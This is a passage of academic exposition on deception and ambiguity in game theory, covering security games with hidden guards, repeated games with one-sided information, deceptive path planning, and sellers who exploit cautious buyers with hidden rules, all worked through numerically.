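A defender can also hide its guards or make them look more numerous than they are. The attacker then becomes the uninformed player, because it no longer knows what payoff to expect from an attack. *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?* (Nguyen and Xu, 2022) compares an attacker that believes what it sees, one that responds to possible deception by playing maximin, and one that reasons about the deception in equilibrium.

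One of their proofs uses a family of games that works as a numerical example. With four targets, the payoffs for the defender and the attacker are:

| | Guard present | No guard |
|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 64, −6 | −6, 6 |
| **Targets 2, 3 and 4** | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |

The defender has one guard and benefits greatly from catching an attacker at target 1. Without deception, it guards each target a quarter of the time. The attacker then expects a payoff of 3 from any target and picks target 1, which gives the defender 11.5.

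Now suppose the defender can make any target's protection look up to 30 percentage points lower than it is. An attacker who believes what it sees thinks target 1 has a guard 22% of the time, when it really has one 52% of the time. It attacks target 1 expecting 3.36 but gets −0.24, and the defender gets 30.4. Without deception, the defender could get only 29 even with a guard for every target, because an attacker who sees too much protection at target 1 goes elsewhere.

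A maximin attacker assumes that every target may have 0.3 more protection than it can see. The defender hides as much protection as it can at target 1 and none at the others, so the attacker is right about target 1 but overestimates the protection at the rest. It picks target 1 and gets 1.92, the amount maximin guarantees it, when any other target would have given it 3.12. The defender gets 17.8.

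| Attacker | True protection of target 1 | Visible protection of target 1 | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No deception possible** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 11.5 | 3 |
| **Believes what it sees** | 0.52 | 0.22 | 30.4 | −0.24 |
| **Plays maximin** | 0.34 | 0.04 | 17.8 | 1.92 |
| **Reasons in equilibrium** | 0.25 | Irrelevant | −2.73 | 3 |

Nguyen and Xu prove that deceiving a maximin attacker never gives the defender more than it could get with unlimited guards and no deception. Maximin therefore limits the defender's gain from deception without eliminating it. In this example, the attacker still loses more than a third of the payoff it would get if the defender were honest.

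In the equilibrium that Nguyen and Xu describe, the attacker ignores what it sees because the defender may have arranged it. The defender therefore can't influence the attacker by committing to visible protection, and the players in effect move at the same time. The attacker picks target 1 only about 2% of the time and gets a payoff of 3, the same as without deception. The defender's payoff falls from 11.5 to −2.73, so the defender would be better off if everyone knew it couldn't hide anything.

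This result seems too pessimistic for a defender whose number of guards is known. Suppose the defender visibly guards target 1 slightly less than a quarter of the time and the others slightly more, so that the visible protection adds up to one full guard. The attacker then knows that nothing is hidden. Its best choice is to attack target 1, which gives the defender almost 11.5. An attacker who ignored this display would not be choosing its best reply, so the proposed equilibrium fails in this example. The heavy loss is more plausible if the attacker doesn't know how many guards there are.

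Nguyen and Xu also ran simulations with 100 targets, in which the defender could misrepresent each probability by at most 0.05 or 0.15. The defender gained significantly against both the trusting attacker and the maximin attacker, and gained more with the larger limit. It lost heavily against the equilibrium attacker, but the figures for that loss rely on the same theorem, so they aren't an independent test of it.

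### Misjudging how the attacker chooses

A deceiver needs to predict how its opponent will respond to the false picture, including how it will choose between options that look equally good. In the example with four targets, the trusting attacker thinks all four are equally attractive. The defender gets 30.4 only if the attacker picks target 1. If the attacker chooses among the four at random, the defender gets 5.08 on average.

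Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, study this problem in a computer network where the defender places decoys among real machines. They compare decoy plans for a perfect attacker, who breaks ties in the defender's favour, with plans for a fallible attacker, who follows quantal response. They prove that if a plan leaves several targets exactly tied, even an almost perfect quantal attacker spreads its attacks evenly over them, so the defender gets the average of its payoffs at those targets instead of the highest. Changing the plan slightly to break the tie doesn't work either, because a fallible attacker hardly notices small differences.

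In their main test, on a network of 16 machines, the standard plan left five targets tied. The defender's predicted payoff was −76.92, but the payoff against quantal attackers was between −77.41 and −77.45. Plans designed for fallible attackers did better in all 36 comparisons, even when designed with the wrong *λ*, but only by 0.03 to 0.49. With an older method of scoring the same vulnerabilities, the tied targets differed much more in value to the defender, and the standard plan's payoff was about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1.

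Rahman and colleagues also tested a plan designed for *λ* = 2 against 18 kinds of attacker, many of which didn't follow quantal response. It did better than the standard plan against 12, about the same against two, and slightly worse against four that always or often chose a single best target. A maximin plan, designed for the worst of six values of *λ*, had almost the same worst result as the plan designed for *λ* = 2 (−77.37 compared with −77.36).

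The gains of 46% to 175% claimed in the abstract come from a separate test in which each configuration had its own payoff scale. They are hard to reconcile with gains of less than half a point on losses of about 77. The better-supported finding is that a deceiver shouldn't count on its opponent to break ties in the deceiver's favor.

### What the finding depends on

In security games, a deceptive attacker wants the defender to play maximin. Less protection at a target always helps an attacker who strikes there and hurts the defender, so the attacker does best by lowering the defender's payoff as far as it can.

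Nguyen and Xu's 2019 paper shows how this fails when interests partly agree. Two people want to go out together, and each gets nothing if they go to different places. The leader gets 2 at the opera and 1 at a basketball game, while the follower gets 1 at the opera and 2 at the game. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to the opera. If the leader played maximin, it would choose the opera a third of the time, and the follower would get 4/3 by going to the game. But the follower can do better by pretending that it will go to the game whatever the leader does. The leader then commits to the game and the follower gets 2, so the follower has no reason to push the leader down to maximin. The leader gets 1, which is more than its security value of 2/3.

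In Stackelberg games generally, the security value limits how much a liar can hurt its opponent, but the liar may not want to hurt it that much. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower who can invent its responses freely can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its security value, by threatening to respond to every other commitment in the way that hurts the leader most. Invented responses that fit no set of payoffs might arouse suspicion, but they also prove that the follower can find suitable fake payoffs in polynomial time. The follower can choose these payoffs so that the reported game has only one equilibrium, while giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff.

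The finding also depends on the liar having to act according to the interests it pretends to have. Suppose that in the running game the uninformed player first commits to a probability *p* of playing U, and the informed player sees *p* before choosing a column. With honest play, the uninformed player commits to D and both get 1. If the informed player pretends to have exactly opposed interests, the uninformed player commits to the coin toss, and the informed player chooses L and gets 3.

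No consistent lie can get the informed player more than 3. If the informed player plays L, it gets 1 + 4*p* and the uninformed player gets 1 − *p*. The uninformed player can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin, so *p* is at most 1/2. When the players moved at the same time, the informed player could get 5 by pretending to prefer R and then playing L. Maximin prevents this, but it still gives the informed player 3, as much as the best consistent lie would.

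## What repeated play reveals

In the two-step running game, the informed player's lie earns it 10 only if its opponent learns nothing from the first round. If the opponent does learn from it, the informed player has to weigh the immediate gain from using its knowledge against how much of that knowledge it will reveal.

### When one side knows which payoff table is real

Aumann and Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, two players repeat a zero-sum game. Chance picks one of several payoff tables at the start, with probabilities that both players know, but only the informed player learns which table was picked. After each round, both players see the actions but not the payoffs. Each player cares about its long-run average payoff.

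*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) gives the example of traders who bargain over an asset and learn its final value only at the end. The model depends on hiding the payoffs. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) points out that players who saw them could quickly work out which payoff table was real.

In Aumann and Maschler's best-known example, the two tables are equally likely. The informed player picks the row, and the uninformed player loses whatever the informed player wins.

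| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **First table, Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **First table, Bottom** | 0 | 0 |
| **Second table, Top** | 0 | 0 |
| **Second table, Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

In a single round, the informed player chooses Top in the first table and Bottom in the second. Its average payoff is 1/2 whichever column the uninformed player chooses.

Over many rounds this is a poor strategy, because the first move reveals which table is in play. The uninformed player then answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so the informed player gets 0 in every later round. The informed player does better to ignore what it knows and toss a coin between the rows in every round. The uninformed player then learns nothing and in effect faces the average of the two tables, with 1/2 at top-left and bottom-right. The informed player gets 1/4 per round this way, and no strategy has a higher long-run average.

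If there are only two rounds, the informed player should hide its knowledge in the first and use it in the second. It then gets 1/4 and 1/2, an average of 3/8 per round. If it used its knowledge in the first round, it would get 1/2 and then 0, an average of 1/4.

If the two entries of 1 are −1 instead, the informed player can get 0 in every round by choosing Bottom in the first table and Top in the second. This again reveals the table, but the uninformed player can't use the information. Since 0 is the highest payoff in either table, revealing everything is optimal. Tossing a coin would reduce the informed player's payoff by 1/4 per round.

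If the uninformed player could see the payoffs in the original example, hiding would fail too. The first payoff of 1 would reveal the table, so the informed player could collect it only once.

### The concave envelope

Let *p* be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to the first table, and let *u*(*p*) be the value of the one-round game in which nobody uses the information. In that game, the players face the average of the two tables, weighted *p* and 1 − *p*. In the example with entries of 1, the average table has *p* at top-left and 1 − *p* at bottom-right, so *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). With entries of −1, *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*).

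The informed player can also reveal part of what it knows, by choosing an action that is more likely under one table than under the other. Suppose it wants to move the uninformed player's belief to *p*ₛ with probability λₛ, for several values of *s*. This is possible whenever the new beliefs average out to *p*. The informed player sends signal *s*, which may simply be its choice of row, with probability

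λₛ*p*ₛ/*p* if the first table is real,

λₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)/(1 − *p*) if the second is.

The informed player then plays as if it knew no more than its opponent, which secures *u*(*p*ₛ) per round. Its average payoff is the sum of the λₛ*u*(*p*ₛ), and it chooses the beliefs that make this sum as large as possible.

The highest sum for each *p* forms the concave envelope of *u*, written cav *u*. This is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*, and it looks like a string stretched over the graph of *u*. Aumann and Maschler proved that cav *u*(*p*) is the long-run value of the repeated game. With entries of 1, *u* is already concave, so the informed player reveals nothing. With entries of −1, *u* is 0 at its two ends and negative between them, so cav *u* is 0 everywhere and the informed player reveals everything.

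The informed player does best by revealing only part of what it knows in the pair of tables that Alon and colleagues used to test their deception alarm, an example Gilpin and Sandholm credit to Zamir. The uninformed player chooses a column. It loses 4 with L in the first table only, loses 4 with M in the second only, and loses or gains 2 with R. If the informed player reveals which table is in use, the uninformed player picks the column where it loses nothing, so the informed player gets 0. The informed player also gets 0 on average if it reveals nothing, because the uninformed player can pick R, where its average loss is 0.

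But suppose the informed player chooses Top with probability 3/4 in the first table and 1/4 in the second, then repeats whichever row it chose forever. An opponent who sees Top gives the first table a probability of 3/4. Against Top, the opponent expects to lose 3 per round with L and 1 with M or R, so it chooses M or R and the informed player gets 1 per round. The same is true of Bottom, with the tables reversed.

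| Example | Neither player knows the table | Informed player, one round | Informed player, long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Entries of −1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zamir's tables | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Renault's proof that the informed player can't do better uses the fact that a person who updates beliefs correctly doesn't expect them to move in any particular direction. It follows that the squared changes in the belief can't add up to more than *p*(1 − *p*) on average, however long the game lasts. The informed player can use its knowledge only by playing differently in the two tables, which moves the belief. In most rounds of a long game, it must therefore play almost the same way whichever table is real, so it gets little more than *u* of the current belief.

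The proof also limits what the informed player can gain in a finite number of rounds. With entries of 1, its average over *T* rounds is at most 1/4 + 1/√*T*, or 0.35 for 100 rounds. Hiding its information until the last of those 100 rounds yields an average of 0.2525, and the best strategy's average lies between these two figures. The value per round never increases as the game gets longer.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem doesn't include a way to compute the value. Gilpin and Sandholm calculate *u* on a grid of beliefs. They solve one linear program for each point, then combine the results in a final program. With two tables and payoffs between 0 and 1, 101 grid points are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. With five tables, the grid would need about 4.6 million points.

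Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) extends the theorem to players who see each other's actions imperfectly, and *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) studies payoffs other than the long-run average. But the theorem doesn't carry over to games in which each side knows something the other doesn't. Renault describes an example by Mertens and Zamir in which one player can guarantee only −1/4 per round, while the other can't guarantee to hold that player's payoff below 0. The infinitely repeated game therefore has no value, although each version with a fixed number of rounds has one.

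### Maximin play over the whole game

The uninformed player can't follow the informed player's signals without knowing the informed player's strategy, because the strategy determines what the signals mean. A distrustful player won't want to assume it knows that strategy. Blackwell's theory of approachability gives it a way to play that doesn't require this assumption.

For each table, the uninformed player tracks how much it would have lost per round, on average, if that table were real. It can do this without seeing the payoffs because it sees the actions and knows both tables. It then tries to keep each average below a limit. To find the limits, it draws a straight line that touches cav *u* at *p* and is nowhere below cav *u*. The heights of the line at its two ends are the limits for the two tables. In the example with entries of 1, the line is flat, so both limits are 1/4.

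While both accounts are within their limits, the uninformed player can do anything. Otherwise, it weights each table by how far that table's account is over its limit and plays the best strategy for the weighted table. If the first account is over by *a* and the second by *b*, it chooses Left with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). If only the first account is over, the player always chooses Right, which loses nothing in the first table. By Blackwell's theorem, the expected excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, whatever the informed player does. Renault credits Kohlberg with showing that this strategy is optimal for the uninformed player.

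With entries of 1, the player doesn't even have to believe the stated odds, because it loses at most 1/4 per round in the long run under either table. In general, a player who distrusts the odds can limit its long-run loss per round to the highest point of cav *u* under every table.

This strategy is maximin for the whole repeated game, which isn't the same as repeating a one-round maximin strategy. In this example, a player who doubts the odds and plays maximin for a single round tosses a coin between Left and Right. A player who does this every round ignores everything the informed player's actions reveal and loses 1/2 per round, twice as much as necessary. In Zamir's tables, keeping accounts lowers the worst-case long-run loss from 2 per round to 1.

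Repetition helps in these examples because the uninformed player doesn't know its own payoffs and can respond to evidence about them. In the running game it already knows them, and an opponent who mixes L and R evenly in every round can hold its expected average to 1/2 however long they play. But the uninformed player can still use a strategy based on Blackwell's theorem. It tracks how much more it would have earned by always playing U or always playing D, and chooses between them in proportion to those amounts. Its expected average is then at most 2/√*T* below that of the better fixed row. If the opponent always plays L, this average approaches 1, and if the opponent alternates between L and R, it no longer falls far below 1/2.

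### When extra knowledge hurts

In a zero-sum game, more information can't hurt the player who receives it, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) notes. The player keeps all its old options and the opponent gains no new ones, so the highest payoff the player can guarantee doesn't fall. By the minimax theorem, this is also its equilibrium payoff. But the information may be worth nothing. With entries of 1, knowing the table is worth an extra 1/4 in a single round but nothing per round in the long run.

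*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, which is zero-sum once the payoffs are shifted by a constant. A defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and they split it if both find it. Each gets 1/2 on average if neither knows where the treasure is, but the defender gets 3/4 if only the defender knows. If an adviser tells both of them, each gets 1/2 again.

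In general-sum games, information can hurt the player who has it. Mattsson and colleagues credit this point to Schelling (1960). Their example has two equally likely states of the world. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R. Each payoff pair lists the defender's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct guess** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **No guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
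| **Wrong guess** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without information, the defender declines, because a blind guess averages −3 at best. The attacker expects this and plays R, so the defender gets 3. Now suppose an AI adviser privately tells the defender the true state, and the attacker knows about the adviser. Guessing correctly is the defender's best choice whether the attacker plays L or R, so the attacker plays L and the defender gets 2.

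The defender loses because the attacker knows the defender is informed. If the attacker didn't know about the adviser, it would still play R and the defender would get 4.

A defender who plays maximin will welcome the adviser's help, even though the defender will then get 2 instead of 3, because maximin compares only guaranteed payoffs. Declining guarantees 1, and guessing with the adviser's help guarantees 2.

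Mattsson and colleagues also show that being able to prove a fact can hurt. In their example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which, it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. Now suppose an adviser who wants to help the defender can publicly prove that a strong defender is strong. The adviser always does so, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But when the adviser is silent, the attacker can infer that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, so the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The adviser can't prevent this by deciding to stay silent, because it would still want to speak whenever the defender was strong.

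Information about the opponent's move can also hurt a player. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) mentions games in which the first mover has an advantage and the second mover is worse off for seeing the first move. In Chicken, for example, if both drivers decide by a coin toss, each gets 1.5 on average. If the second driver sees the first one's move before choosing, the first goes straight, and the second does best to yield and get 1. The paper proves that information can hurt a player in almost any game, for some small change in what the players know, unless the allowed changes are restricted. But *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a general class of games in which everyone benefits from more information.

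### Misleading a player who updates its beliefs

Observing an opponent helps a player only if the player interprets the opponent's actions correctly. In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025) study a player who updates its beliefs on the assumption that its opponent follows the equilibrium strategy.

In the main example, an attacker crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards the top row, where a defender moves from side to side. The game ends when the attacker reaches that row, and the defender's loss is the horizontal distance between them, slightly discounted for time. Each player's moves succeed 90% of the time. The defender has one sensor for the attacker's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. Each sensor is correct 70% of the time, and the defender can use only one per step.

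An attacker playing the equilibrium strategy doesn't move sideways early on, because a defender that saw the move would have time to follow. The defender therefore mostly watches the vertical position for the first few steps. A deceptive attacker uses this time to move sideways. When the defender checks the horizontal position, it may get a correct reading and still dismiss it as an error, because it doesn't expect the attacker to be there.

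| Situation | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both players see everything and play the equilibrium | −0.894 |
| Defender has limited sensors, attacker follows the equilibrium | −0.958 |
| Defender has limited sensors, attacker deceives | −2.876 |

The last two figures come from 1,000 simulated games each. The defender loses only 0.064 from having limited sensors when its assumption is correct, and another 1.918 when the assumption is false. Karabag and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 randomly generated games, where deception helped the attacker however the defender chose its sensors.

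They also prove that the attacker never expects less than its security value in the game where both players see everything. The attacker knows what the defender has observed, so it can predict the defender's next move, or the probabilities if the move is random. It always has a reply worth at least its security value if both players follow the equilibrium afterwards. By choosing such a reply at every step, it keeps its expected total from falling below that value. This guarantee doesn't require a long-term plan, although planning ahead can help. In one small example, the deception begins with a move that brings a benefit only later, and an attacker that plans just one step ahead misses it.

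The defender uses strategies from the equilibrium of a game in which it could see everything, and chooses between them using beliefs that may be false, so its loss isn't a failure of maximin play. A maximin defender with the same sensors would have to allow for sideways moves even though equilibrium play makes them unlikely. Karabag and colleagues don't calculate how well such a defender would do, so it isn't clear how much of the loss it could avoid. They also assume that the attacker knows every sensor reading, which few real attackers would.

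### Hiding a destination

*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the defender takes the attacker's behaviour at face value. An attacker travels through a network towards one of two possible goals. The defender sees every move but knows only how likely each goal is to be the real one. For each unit of time that the attacker travels, the defender places one unit of protection at one goal and can't move it later. The attacker wants as little protection as possible at its real goal, and the defender wants the opposite.

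If the defender knew the real goal, it would put all its protection there, and the attacker would take the shortest path. When the defender doesn't know the goal, the attacker has to balance speed against secrecy, because a detour that hides the goal also gives the defender more time to build protection.

In the equilibrium that Rostobaya and colleagues construct, the defender tracks the closest the attacker has come to the more likely goal. If a move brings the attacker closer than before, the defender protects that goal with a probability equal to the new progress divided by the length of the move. Otherwise, it protects the other goal. An attacker heading for the more likely goal therefore faces at least as much protection on average as if the defender had known its destination.

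The attacker reveals its destination gradually. Suppose its two possible goals have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker with the less likely goal follows a single path that at first could lead to either goal. An attacker with the more likely goal leaves this path early with probability 1/3 and stays on it longer with probability 2/3. An attacker still on the path after this point is equally likely to have either goal, since 2/3 of 0.6 is 0.4. The defender's belief therefore stays at one half, and the defender has no reason to prefer either goal. This is the same kind of partial revelation as in Zamir's tables.

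On a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and these odds, the equilibrium defender places an average of 11.4 units at the real goal. Rostobaya and colleagues compared it with a defender who assumes that attackers tend to take short paths and always protects the goal that this assumption makes more likely. That defender averages 11 units at the real goal. It places 15 units there when the less likely goal is real, but only 8.33 when the more likely goal is real. The equilibrium defender places 15 in that case.

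A fixed model is probably more dangerous than the difference of 0.4 suggests, because the attacker in this comparison used its equilibrium strategy. An attacker who knew the defender's model could choose a path that exploits it. The danger also depends on the terrain, since the two defenders did equally well on 20-by-20 grids without obstacles.

The equilibrium defender doesn't have to infer the attacker's goal from its moves. It responds only to the attacker's progress, and uses the odds only to decide which goal to track. Falsely reporting odds of 0.9 instead of 0.6 therefore wouldn't change the defender's behaviour, but a report that made the less likely goal look more likely would.

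## When the opponent creates the uncertainty

An informed player can also exploit a cautious opponent without lying. A seller might truthfully announce that one of two sets of rules applies, without saying which. A buyer who plans for the worst then judges each option by the set of rules that is worse for it. A seller who knows this can choose the two sets so that her choice benefits him.

### Worst cases over probabilities

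Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described two urns, each with 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 blue, and the second holds red and blue in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on blue. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices, because if the chance of drawing red from it is below 50%, the chance of drawing blue must be above 50%.

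Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does explain them. The agent considers a set *P* of probability distributions and values an option *f* at

min over *π* in *P* of the expected utility of *f* under *π*.

If *P* contains every possible mix of balls, each bet on the second urn is worth zero. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and they use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty without known probabilities. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when *P* contains one distribution, and the same as maximin when *P* contains all of them. *P* resembles the belief sets in earlier sections, but it can cover anything the agent is unsure of, including the rules of a sale.

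### Selling under hidden rules

Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017), in *The design of ambiguous mechanisms*, show that a seller can profit from hiding some of the rules he has committed to. Suppose a buyer values a good at 2 or 1 with equal odds, and only she knows which. A fixed price of 1 always sells and a fixed price of 2 sells half the time, so either earns the seller 1 on average. Instead, he asks the buyer to report her value and says that he has sealed one of these rules in an envelope:

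| Buyer reports | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| **Low value** | Gets the good for 1 | Gets nothing |
| **High value** | Gets the good for 2 | Gets the good for 2 |
| **Seller's average if reports are true** | 1.5 | 1 |

A high-value buyer gains nothing by telling the truth. If she claims a low value, she gains 1 under rule A and nothing under rule B, so her worst case is also zero. Judged by her worst case, she has no reason to lie, and the seller can give her a reason to be truthful by charging 1.99 instead of 2. If the envelope contains rule A, he earns 1.5, or slightly less if he charges 1.99.

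The buyer never gets less than the 0 she would get by walking away. But at a price of 1.99, her caution makes her accept a certain 0.01 instead of an option that pays either 0 or 1. This is exploitation in sense (b), because a lie would have brought her 1, and in sense (c), because the seller profits from knowing how she reasons.

### Would the seller really use the other rule?

The buyer can object that a seller who expects her to tell the truth will always choose rule A. A buyer who considers only rational opponents when working out the worst case will therefore ignore rule B, claim a low value, and get the good for 1, so the seller earns 1 again.

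Di Tillio, Kos and Messner's 2012 working paper, which has the same title as the article, rules out such cases with a condition called consistency, which requires every rule the seller says he might use to earn him the same amount, given how the buyer responds. The example violates this condition because rule A earns 1.5 and rule B earns 1. The seller could make them equal by charging a high-value buyer only 1 under rule A, but then both rules would earn 1, no more than a fixed price.

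Hidden rules provably never help the seller when the buyer has only two possible values. The only tempting lie is for a high-value buyer to claim a low value, and one rule is enough to deter it. Every rule earns the seller the same amount, so the seller could announce that one openly without losing revenue.

With three possible values, there are more lies to deter, and different rules can deter different lies. In their first example, the buyer values the good at 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The best fixed price is 4, which earns 2 on average. The seller can do better with these rules:

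| Buyer reports | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | No sale | Pays 1 |
| **2** | Pays 1 | No sale |
| **4** | Pays 4 | Pays 4 |

Each rule earns 2.25, so the buyer can't dismiss either. A buyer with a value of 4 fears the first rule if she claims a value of 1 and the second if she claims 2. The paper's general formula implies that no consistent set of rules earns more than 2.25.

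The buyer is no worse off here than under the fixed price of 4, which gives every buyer a gain of zero. A buyer with a value of 2 gains 1 if the first rule applies. The seller earns the extra 0.25 by selling to people he would not have sold to at the fixed price.

### Adding irrelevant questions

The seller can get around the result for two values by asking about something irrelevant to the sale. Suppose the buyer again values the good at 2 or 1, and the seller asks her to toss a coin privately and report how it lands along with her value. Under one rule, the seller refuses to sell to buyers who report a low value and heads, and under the other, to those who report a low value and tails. Other low-value buyers pay 1, and high-value buyers pay 2.

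Each rule now earns 1.25, so the scheme is consistent. If the buyer draws a number from one to ten instead and each of ten rules excludes one number, every rule earns 1.45. With more numbers, the average approaches the 1.5 that the first example promised, which is all the buyer's value. (The example in the working paper uses values of 3 and 1, for which two labels raise the average from 1.5 to 1.75.)

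If values are spread smoothly over an interval, the seller doesn't need labels. For each possible value, he can have a rule that refuses to sell to anyone who reports exactly that value and charges everyone else what they report. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that this extracts the buyer's whole surplus, and that the seller doesn't need to know how the values are distributed. The result requires the buyer to be extremely cautious. With ten rules, a high-value buyer who claimed a low value would gain 1 under nine of them, but she judges the lie only by the tenth, the worst one for her.

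The seller still profits from some milder forms of caution. Di Tillio and colleagues use the same values of 1, 2 and 4, but with a buyer who thinks the two rules equally likely and dislikes not knowing which one applies. For the degree of dislike they assume, the seller could charge a buyer with a value of 4 about 3.65 and earn about 2.08, which is 4% more than the fixed price earns. The gain is 12.5% when the buyer strictly assumes the worst case.

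### A coin toss defeats the scheme

The buyer can protect herself by randomising. If her value is 4 and she tosses a coin to decide whether to report 1 or 2, she has a 1/2 chance of getting the good under either rule and pays 1/2 on average. This guarantees her an expected gain of 1.5, while telling the truth gains her nothing. In the scheme with ten numbers, a high-value buyer who claims a low value and picks her number at random guarantees herself 0.9. If all high-value buyers do this, the seller earns 0.9 on average, less than he would earn with a fixed price.

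Di Tillio and colleagues reply that the seller can require the buyer to report in person. She can still toss a coin first, but once it has landed, she has to decide whether to follow it. If following it means reporting 1, her worst case is again zero, so a truthful report that brings her even 0.01 looks better.

This reply works only against a buyer who reconsiders after the toss and applies the worst-case rule again to each single report. The maximin players of earlier sections judge a whole mixed strategy before the draw and then follow it, so the seller's scheme doesn't exploit them.

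In Bose and Renou (2014), a mediator relays participants' messages in a deliberately ambiguous way before anyone acts. This can bring about outcomes that would be impossible if everyone acted on their original beliefs.

### An auction with falling prices

Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity*, study a seller who doesn't create any ambiguity. Two buyers are already unsure how much the other values the good, and the seller arranges the auction so that they have to face this doubt repeatedly. Each buyer's value lies between 0 and 1. The auction works as follows:

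1. The seller commits to a falling list of prices and announces it.
2. At each price, he picks one buyer at random and secretly offers her the good.
3. If she refuses, he secretly offers it to the other buyer at the same price.
4. If both refuse, he moves to the next price. If both refuse the last price, he keeps the good.

A buyer's set *P* contains every distribution of the form

(1 − *ε*)*F* + *εL*,

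where *F* is her best estimate of the other buyer's value and *L* can be any distribution at all. This is called epsilon-contamination, and *ε* measures how much she doubts her estimate.

Suppose a buyer with value *v* hears an offer at price *p*, and the next price is lower by Δ. Buying now gains her *v* − *p* for certain. If she waits, the worst case gives a probability of at least *ε* to the other buyer taking the good first, so waiting is worth at most (1 − *ε*)(*v* − *p* + Δ). She therefore buys now if

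*ε*(*v* − *p*) ≥ (1 − *ε*)Δ.

The seller can make the right side as small as he likes by cutting the price in smaller steps, but the left side doesn't shrink with the steps. Since the price falls by only Δ at a time, a buyer who refuses the first offer can gain at most about Δ/*ε*, which is 0.01 when *ε* = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001.

Bose and Daripa prove that, for any small amounts *δ* and *η*, the seller can choose prices so that no buyer gains more than *δ* and the only buyers who never buy have values below *η*. This requires many prices. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, their formula takes more than 1,100 steps to lower the price from 0.95 to 0.05.

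### How the worst case shifts

*Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment* (Bose and Mutuswami, 2012) uses a simpler version with one buyer, who doesn't know the seller's costs. A third party calls out falling prices, and the sale ends if the seller refuses to go lower. Suppose the buyer values the good at 1, and the price falls from 0.99 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01. She gives 90% weight to the belief that the seller will accept 0.50, and has no idea how the remaining 10% is distributed.

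Before the sale starts, the best plan appears to be to wait for 0.50. The worst case is that the seller drops out first with probability 0.1, which leaves her an expected gain of 0.45. But when the price reaches 0.51, she compares a certain gain of 0.49 with a worst case of 0.45, and prefers to buy. If she foresees this, she also knows that waiting at 0.52 means buying at 0.51, and the same comparison applies at higher prices:

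| Price | Gain from buying now | Worst case if she buys at the next price |
|---|---|---|
| **0.92** | 0.08 | 0.081 |
| **0.91** | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| **0.51** | 0.49 | 0.45 |

If she accepts when indifferent, she buys at 0.91 and gains 0.09. At each price, she fears a 10% chance that the seller will drop out before the next one. She uses a different distribution each time, because the doubtful part totals only 10% and so no distribution in her original set puts 10% on every step.

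This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent prefers one plan at the start and predictably prefers another later, although nothing unexpected has happened. Bose and Mutuswami explain that it can arise only if, after some piece of news, the worst distribution differs from the original worst one updated for that news. An agent with a single distribution never has this problem.

It also explains why the falling price extracts more from buyers than any auction in which they report their values once. Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape showed in 2006 that the best one-shot auction leaves such buyers with a surplus, which for small *ε* is close to what buyers without ambiguity would get. In ordinary auction theory, the revelation principle implies that a seller can achieve with one round of truthful reports whatever he can achieve with a longer procedure. The principle fails here because a falling price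 makes the buyer judge her plan again at every step instead of only once.

The result assumes that the buyers know the price list and how the other buyer will respond to it, don't mind how long the auction takes, and correctly foresee their own later choices. It also assumes that when they learn the good is still available, they update every distribution in their set by Bayes' rule. The seller doesn't need to know *F*, and a lower limit on *ε* is enough for him to set the prices.

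The form of the doubt matters most. Bose and Daripa acknowledge that their result is specific to epsilon-contamination, which lets a buyer fear a sizeable risk in a price cut of any size, however small. If the buyer in the example were sure that each cut carried no more than a 1% risk, waiting one step would be worth at least 0.99 times her current gain plus 0.01. That is always more than she would gain by buying now, so she would wait for 0.50.

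### Keeping to a plan, or refusing to take part

One reply is that a rational buyer should update her beliefs so that her choices stay consistent. Bose and Mutuswami note that Epstein and Schneider identified sets of distributions, called rectangular, for which updating each distribution separately never causes inconsistency. In such a set, any one-step risk that the buyer considers possible can follow any other.

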